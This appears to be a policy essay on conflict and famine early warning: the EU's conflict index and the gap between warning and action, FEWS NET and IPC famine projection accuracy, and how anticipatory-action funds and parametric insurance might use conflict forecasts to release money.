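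The model is available to officials, but its role in their decisions is unclear. In January 2024 the EEAS was still working out how to add the model's results to the warning system. Corbane, Galariotis and Valli describe the model as one of four tools on Science4Peace, a JRC web portal for policymakers. The JRC's Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre lists it among the resources that support the warning system. The 2023 rules don't mention the model, so it has no formal part in choosing the priority countries.

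### Recommendations without money

In *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, Bressan (2024) judges the selection and analysis of countries a success, but the system lacks mechanisms to ensure sustained preventive action. Delegations must report what they did, but they usually get no extra budget and are not obliged to carry out the recommendations. The European Commission keeps its right to decide what spending to propose, so an action plan cannot commit money by itself.

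Most of the spending that the EU and its members label as prevention goes to managing acute crises. In Georgia, the EU increased its crisis-prevention spending only after war broke out in 2008, despite specific outside warnings. In Burkina Faso, its investment began to rise only in 2016, after the crisis had begun.

These cases show how the EU tends to behave, but they are weak evidence about the warning system. The war in Georgia came six years before the system started, and the warnings in these cases came from outside it. As Bressan acknowledges, a fair evaluation would compare spending with the system's own recommendations, which outsiders can't do while the list of countries is secret.

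The problem doesn't seem to have gone away. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on a March 2025 workshop where participants described the gap between warning and action as persistent. Their explanations included a shortage of money for early action and policymakers' resistance to algorithmic decisions.

Bressan proposes that the EU copy humanitarian agencies, which agree in advance on what actions a forecast will trigger and set aside the money for them. The EU would need to adapt these agreements to slower kinds of prevention, with dedicated funding and stronger follow-up.

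If a country's score in the index determined its funding, most of the money would go to places already at war, because the score mostly reflects past violence. It would be better to tie the money to the directors' decision, for example by giving each of the ten countries a fixed sum for its action plan. Officials would still choose the countries, but they could no longer choose one and then fund nothing there. Some of the money would go to countries that would have stayed peaceful anyway, which is tolerable if it pays for schools or jobs.

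### No warning, disbelief and inaction

Money committed in advance helps only if officials receive a warning and believe it. In *Warning about War* (2019), the political scientists Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warning as a problem of persuasion. Drawing on this research, Bressan objects to blaming every failure on a lack of political will, because officials can't be expected to act on vague warnings from unclear sources. People who issue warnings need to be credible and to take account of the constraints and trade-offs officials face.

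A failure to act on a danger can therefore mean that nobody warned officials, that they didn't believe the warning, or that they believed it and did nothing, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

The ICEWS civil-war model and PRIO's long-range model both missed the 2011 war in Libya. Bressan argues that the Arab uprisings were not so surprising to analysts of the region, because poverty and other risk factors were long-standing. But such risk factors don't show that a war will start within months. The remedy for missing warnings is better forecasting, including scenario exercises that look for dangers that the models don't cover. The EEAS uses such exercises only for countries it has already made a priority, so they can't draw attention to one that everybody has overlooked.

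The United States warned its allies for months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but some European governments did not believe it. France's armed forces chief, Thierry Burkhard, told *Le Monde* that March that the Americans had been right, and that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to steer Russia towards other options. The EU's index could not have settled the disagreement, because it covers only conflicts within countries. A habit of taking dissent seriously might have helped. Bressan identifies shared biases within teams as an obstacle, and cites Meyer's finding that successful warnings within the EEAS have depended partly on analysts being able to bypass the hierarchy at the right moment.

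Mali before 2012 is probably a case of inaction. In a chart in Bressan's brief, the warning period starts in January 2009, three years before the crisis, yet the EU made no serious effort at prevention. Officials evidently knew of the danger, because the EU's 2011 security and development strategy for the Sahel covered Mali, though spending figures can't prove that they believed the warnings. The remedy in such a case is to provide money for prevention and oblige officials to use it.

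A more accurate model might have helped in Libya. It would probably have made little difference in the other two cases.

### Human judgement between forecast and action

The EU has good reasons not to let the index trigger a response by itself. The index relies on slow-changing data, so it doesn't reflect recent events such as a new military alliance or last week's mutiny. It also doesn't estimate whether outside help would work. Most warnings about peaceful countries are false, so someone needs to check them before the EU does anything costly or intrusive. And when officials make the decision, parliaments and voters can hold them accountable for it.

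The most obvious drawback is delay, since an action plan may come up to a year after a warning, and funding later still. Horizon scanning is quicker, and Bressan cites the April 2023 escalation in Sudan as an example of what it can detect about six months ahead. But the full procedure may take longer than six months to produce a plan.

Human judgement also makes the decisions less consistent. The index applies the same formula to every country, but analysts rarely have to state their views in standard terms, so a persuasive colleague can count for more than strong evidence. The yearly cycle has partly protected the EU's priorities from the influence of news coverage. The 2023 rules let departments add and drop countries during the year, which makes the system more responsive but weakens that protection.

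Bressan recommends that analysts state their judgements as percentages, so that the EU can check them later. Some analysts object that the only threshold that matters is 51%, or "more likely than not". But cheap mediation can be worthwhile at a much lower risk, and an official who waits for a 51% risk will ignore almost every warning about a country still at peace.

The EU could test whether its officials improve on the index by keeping each year's index ranking, analysts' percentages and directors' final choice, and comparing all three with what happened. Bressan wants the European Parliament to press for this kind of comparison between sources and methods. Until the EU makes one, nobody outside it can tell whether the directors' list of ten countries is better than the list the model would have produced.

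## Famine and food-crisis funds: forecasts that release money by rule

Humanitarian agencies already use the kind of arrangement that Bressan recommends to the EU. They agree on a threshold, a plan and a sum of money before a disaster, and release the money when a forecast crosses the threshold. Nearly all of this "anticipatory action" deals with floods, storms and drought, but some agencies want to extend it to conflict.

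### A threshold, a plan and money

In July 2020 the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) released $5.2 million for Bangladesh because a flood forecast had crossed a threshold designed by the Red Cross and Red Crescent (Wagner and Jaime, *An Agenda for Expanding Forecast-Based Action to Situations of Conflict*, Global Public Policy Institute, 2020). Torero Cullen, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reports in *FSFC* that a week before the floods, 23,000 families received $53 each, which appreciably reduced their farm losses. When floods came again in 2021, acting early cost half as much as the 2019 response, when help had arrived more than 100 days after the worst of the emergency.

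Setting the threshold in advance lets officials make the hardest decision at a calmer time. Wagner and Jaime note that officials fear wasting money on a forecast that proves wrong, and get little reward for a disaster that does less damage than it might have. By agreeing on a threshold, they accept beforehand that some payments will turn out to be unnecessary.

These arrangements are still small. Torero Cullen counts 107 of them in 47 countries in 2023. Agencies activated them 93 times that year, spending $198 million on 12.8 million people, or about $15 per person. Humanitarian appeals totaled $51.7 billion the year before.

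### Warnings and aid in Somalia

Somalia shows why donors wanted rules for releasing money. From late 2010 the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US government service founded in 1985, warned of a severe food crisis there. Most of the aid came only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Researchers later estimated that about 260,000 people had died, half of them young children.

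Drought returned in 2016, and some agencies acted early. The charity Concern Worldwide responded to a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern that often brings drought to Somalia. According to Wagner and Jaime, it gave families cash, as well as fodder to keep their animals producing milk. In early 2017, FEWS NET and the UN warned of famine again. This time donors sent large sums within months, and no famine was declared.

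Forecasters warned of famine in both 2011 and 2017, so better forecasting doesn't explain the difference. Earlier funding probably helped in 2017, but aid agencies also had better access. In 2011 the Islamist group al-Shabaab held much of the worst-hit area and had banned several agencies, and US counter-terrorism law made others reluctant to work there. Donors in 2017 also remembered the consequences of waiting in 2011.

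The UN then tried to make early action less dependent on memory. In June 2020 CERF released $15 million under a prior agreement for anticipatory action in Somalia, in response to a projected rise in food insecurity. Funding on this scale can start a response early but is too small to sustain one. US aid to Somalia alone later reached $770 million under the Biden administration, about 50 times as much.

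Fewer Somalis received food aid during the 2026 crisis after the larger sums disappeared. NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that the United States froze nearly all humanitarian aid to Somalia in January, after accusing Somali officials of seizing food aid. The World Food Programme, which had been feeding about 2 million Somalis a month with the help of US money, was feeding 350,000 on half rations by August.

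In September the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, governments and charities use to grade hunger, projected that 5.4 million Somalis would be in crisis or worse by the end of the year. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026) also warned of a famine among displaced people in Baidoa, a city in the south, if El Niño brought severe flooding and drove more people from their homes. The worst of the flooding didn't come, and in November the IPC withdrew the famine warning and lowered the national figure to 5.3 million.

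The September warning was conditional on a flood, so scoring it as a false alarm would be unfair. But anyone writing a trigger has to decide beforehand whether a "plausible worst-case scenario" is enough to release money. In Baidoa, a trigger that accepted such a scenario would have released money for a famine that didn't happen, but the money would hardly have been wasted, because people there were still one step short of famine in November.

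### The accuracy of famine projections

FEWS NET and the IPC both grade areas from phase 1 (minimal hunger) to phase 5 (famine), with phase 3 a crisis and phase 4 an emergency. For an area to be in famine, at least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day.

Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, checked FEWS NET's projections for 25 African countries from 2009 to 2020 and found them 84% accurate. According to *Five levels of famine prevention*, the 84% applies to identifying crises of phase 3 or worse, and accuracy for famine itself was only 29%. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compared projections with later assessments and found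 78% accuracy overall, with large differences between regions and periods.

The 84% and 78% are less reassuring than they look because hunger tends to persist, as war does, and a rule that every area will stay in its present phase might also score well. Overall accuracy also combines two errors with very different consequences. Aid goes where people need it less if a projection is too high, and people go without aid if it is too low. A fund should know the rate of each error at the phase it uses as its trigger.

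*Five levels of famine prevention* suggests that the 29% may be low because famine warnings prompt aid that prevents the famine. This explanation only makes sense if 29% is the share of famine projections that came true. If the share without aid would have been 84%, the same as for crises, aid must have prevented 55 of every 100 projected famines. That is a lot, but food aid prevents famine much more reliably than mediation prevents war, so successful intervention could distort this record far more than it distorts the conflict models' records. Famine is also rarer than crisis, which would lower the share of correct warnings even if nobody responded to them.

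FEWS NET's forecasts have clearly influenced decisions, which cannot be shown for most conflict models. In 2024 they helped USAID, the US aid agency, organise airdrops of food into Sudan's Nuba Mountains. Colin Thomas-Jensen, then a national security adviser at the agency, told NPR that the data let it identify specific towns and counties.

### FEWS NET since 2025

A trigger works only if someone keeps producing the data. The Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid suspended FEWS NET for six months in early 2025. The service later resumed, but it has published nothing on hunger in Gaza since autumn 2025, and in August 2026 it left Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen out of its regular outlook. *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* puts the number of people likely to face a food crisis or worse in those three countries at 38.1 million.

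Jeremy Konyndyk, a former USAID official who now runs Refugees International, believes the administration didn't want its own service to document the damage from its aid cuts. The State Department told NPR that coverage has always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. On 31 August it promised that reporting on all three countries would resume in September.

Whatever the motive, a fund that relied on FEWS NET alone would have had no current projection for Somalia that August, as the crisis worsened. The IPC was still publishing, so a fund whose rules named it as a second source could have kept operating.

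### FAO's food-crisis facility

The most ambitious plan to add conflict to this kind of funding is FAO's Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility, which the G7 governments endorsed in June 2024. FAO's *The Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility* (2025) lists conflict among the 12 risks the facility would cover, along with hazards such as drought, locusts and pandemics.

About half of the first $100 million would be a cash reserve for fairly frequent shocks. The other half would buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers and large funds) against rare and severe ones. Torero Cullen puts the dividing line at shocks that occur once in 25 years on average.

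He calculates that $53 million could buy up to $745 million of cover for shocks that come once in 25 to 100 years, at a premium of 7.11%. If that is a yearly rate, as premiums usually are, half of the $100 million would pay for roughly one year of cover. With at most a 4% chance of a payout each year, the average payout would be no more than about $30 million a year. This isn't a reason to reject the plan, since people buy insurance to have money in the worst years. But the facility would probably not receive the $745 million in any given year, and it would need new money or investment returns every year to keep the cover.

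In mid-2025 FAO announced that it had "launched" the facility, but that September FAO (2025) presented an "updated blueprint" and was still looking for the $100 million it needed to activate it. In February 2026 PRIO, reporting on VIEWS's part of the work, wrote that the mechanism "has not been launched yet" and was still in research and development. In April VIEWS was still calling its research on conflict triggers preliminary.

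When FAO launched the facility in 2025, it had a plan and an appeal for money but could not pay out. The facility therefore has no record yet to show whether conflict forecasts can be used to release money by rule.

### How a conflict index would trigger a payout

Parametric insurance pays when a measurement crosses an agreed level, whatever the actual damage, so it pays much faster than ordinary insurance, which requires a damage assessment first. Torero Cullen gives the example of a trigger for Haiti that releases money if a cyclone of category 3 or above affects more than 500,000 people. At least six storms between 1963 and 2016 would have met these conditions, about one every nine years, and each would have triggered a payment of half the full sum.

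VIEWS describes its index for FAO as a way to identify spikes in conflict that could trigger such insurance. A simple version might work like this:

1. VIEWS forecasts the number of deaths in each country over the next few months.
2. The index compares the forecast with what is normal for that country, so that a long war at a steady level doesn't trigger a payout every month.
3. FAO and the reinsurers look at past values and choose a threshold that the index would have crossed about once in 25 years.
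4. If a new forecast crosses the threshold, the reinsurers pay and aid agencies start a plan they have already agreed on.

Choosing the threshold would be difficult because the death counts that VIEWS uses start in 1989, so a country's record would include only one or two events of this size, and often none. War years also come in clusters, so a country where fighting has just restarted has more than a 4% chance of a bad year. Reinsurers would know this and raise the price or refuse to renew the cover just when it was most needed.

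The other problem is what insurers call basis risk, the chance that the measurement and the damage don't match. Suppose the facility covers 50 countries for ten years, and each has a 4% chance a year of a severe food crisis caused by conflict. That makes 20 crises. Suppose also that the threshold is set so that there are 20 payouts. Every payout that goes to the wrong place or year then leaves one real crisis without money:

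| Share of payouts followed by a crisis | Payouts with a crisis | Payouts without a crisis | Crises without a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The bottom row roughly matches ConflictForecast's accuracy in forecasting outbreaks of conflict in peaceful countries a year ahead. About one in five of its warnings is right, and it predicts about one in five outbreaks. An index would do better for wars already under way, where a warning is less useful.

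If the insurance pays out when there is no crisis, the money would still help people, since many of the countries covered are poor enough to make good use of cash or food in any year. The main drawbacks are higher premiums later and a loss of donors' confidence. Failing to pay out in a crisis is worse, because people who need help would have to wait for an ordinary appeal, and donors might respond slowly if they believed the insurance had dealt with the problem.

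FAO could reduce both errors by basing payouts on recorded deaths instead of forecast deaths, much as the Haiti trigger counts people affected by a storm. But the money would then come later, and any errors in the recorded data would carry over into the index. The database entry that apparently put much of the Tigray war's death toll into one square and one month could have triggered a large payout at the wrong time.

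### Why drought is easier

The Centre for Humanitarian Data helps the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA) design triggers for climate shocks and disease outbreaks. In *Assessing the technical feasibility of conflict prediction for anticipatory action*, it reviewed the research on conflict prediction for OCHA and advised against relying on conflict models alone, partly because they predict new conflicts poorly and partly because there is no clear link between the conflict they predict and the need for aid.

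That missing link may be as serious as the weak forecasts. A besieging army can starve a city while relatively few people die in the kind of fighting that VIEWS mainly forecasts. The Centre for Humanitarian Data recommends more work on predicting the humanitarian effects of conflict instead of the conflict itself. VIEWS is trying to forecast how many people will need aid, but had not released any of these forecasts by February 2026.

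Displacement may be easier to forecast. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* describes forecasts that aim to identify places where known causes of displacement are persisting or getting worse, not necessarily to predict an entirely new crisis. It argues that these forecasts are improving quickly and that the larger gap is in agreeing on actions and funding beforehand.

A drought trigger can use satellite measurements of rainfall, which neither a government nor a rebel group can change. The parties to a war, however, can influence both the violence and the reporting of it. A government could keep reporters out and hold down the count, and local authorities who stood to gain from the aid could exaggerate it, though it seems far-fetched that anyone would start a massacre to collect insurance that goes to aid agencies. Hunger data have some of the same weakness. Michelle Jurkovich, who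 studies food aid policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, warned in the NPR report that a system loses credibility if governments can decide where analysts collect data.

Early warnings can also help armed groups. In 2010 and 2011 the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative watched the border between Sudan and South Sudan by satellite for signs of attacks on civilians. According to Wagner and Jaime, nobody had agreed on what to do with the images, so the researchers judged that releasing them carried too high a risk of giving armed groups an advantage.

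Payouts for expected wars also raise a problem of neutrality, because aid agencies can usually work in a war only if all sides tolerate them. Unlike a payout for a drought, a payout for an expected war implies that outsiders think the government is about to lose control or attack its own people. The government might respond by refusing visas or closing roads. Some aid workers also fear that moving supplies into an area before the fighting could supply one side or draw an attack.

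### GPPi's proposals

Wagner and Jaime respond to these worries by separating two kinds of action that people tend to discuss together.

The first uses weather forecasts in countries at war. Conflict makes aid harder to deliver, but the trigger is still as reliable as any other drought or flood trigger. In February 2018, for instance, drought indicators triggered an FAO plan for rice farmers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. FAO had drawn up the plan in peacetime, but violence had since driven many farmers off their land, so FAO gave them paid work and support for other livelihoods instead of help to protect a rice crop.

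The second uses forecasts of conflict itself. It would try to reduce the suffering a war causes rather than prevent the war. Much of the work, such as preparing shelter, medicine and cash where displaced people are likely to arrive, could take place outside the war zone. This reduces the danger to neutrality, though a neighbouring government may not want to say publicly that it expects refugees.

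For both kinds, Wagner and Jaime propose checking five things before starting: the forecast, the actions, the money, people with enough authority to push the plan through, and a way to reach the people affected. They want donors to make their funding more flexible and coordinating bodies to encourage pilot projects. They also want aid agencies to publish their plans, involve local communities in writing them, and check that the aid won't worsen the conflict.

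This is sensible, but for the second kind it is mostly a research agenda. Wagner and Jaime leave several questions open, including how accurate conflict forecasts are. They also want local governments and militias to accept the predictions. Making that a strict condition would rule out some of the worst cases, because a government planning to attack civilians won't endorse a forecast of the attack.

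The Start Fund, which belongs to a network of aid organisations, keeps money ready to act early on conflict but has no fixed trigger for releasing it. A member's country office raises an alert, and a committee of members approves or rejects it within 72 hours. In *Rethinking anticipatory action in conflict situations*, Howson argues that this suits conflict better than a fixed trigger, which may miss the moment to act, but accepts that the committee's information can be incomplete or biased.

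Before Kenya's disputed election in 2017, the fund released £300,000 for food, supplies and local radio messages calling for peace. One of the three scenarios its members had prepared for occurred, but some of the violence they expected did not, and they returned part of the money, which an insurance payout wouldn't normally allow. In Nigeria in 2019, none of the predicted election violence happened. The network concluded that it had worked in the right communities, but the peaceful election could mean either that the intervention succeeded or that the forecast was a false alarm.

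Wagner and Jaime count seven such alerts about violence or displacement between 2017 and 2020, far too few to measure how often the committee is right. But acting costs only a few hundred thousand pounds, so it is worthwhile at a much lower risk than the cost formula would require for a large intervention. The Start Fund also avoids the EU's main problem, because its members don't have to look for money after deciding to act. Committing money in advance and leaving the final decision to people looks more workable for conflict at present than an automatic payout, though agencies can already use automatic triggers for drought and floods in countries at war.
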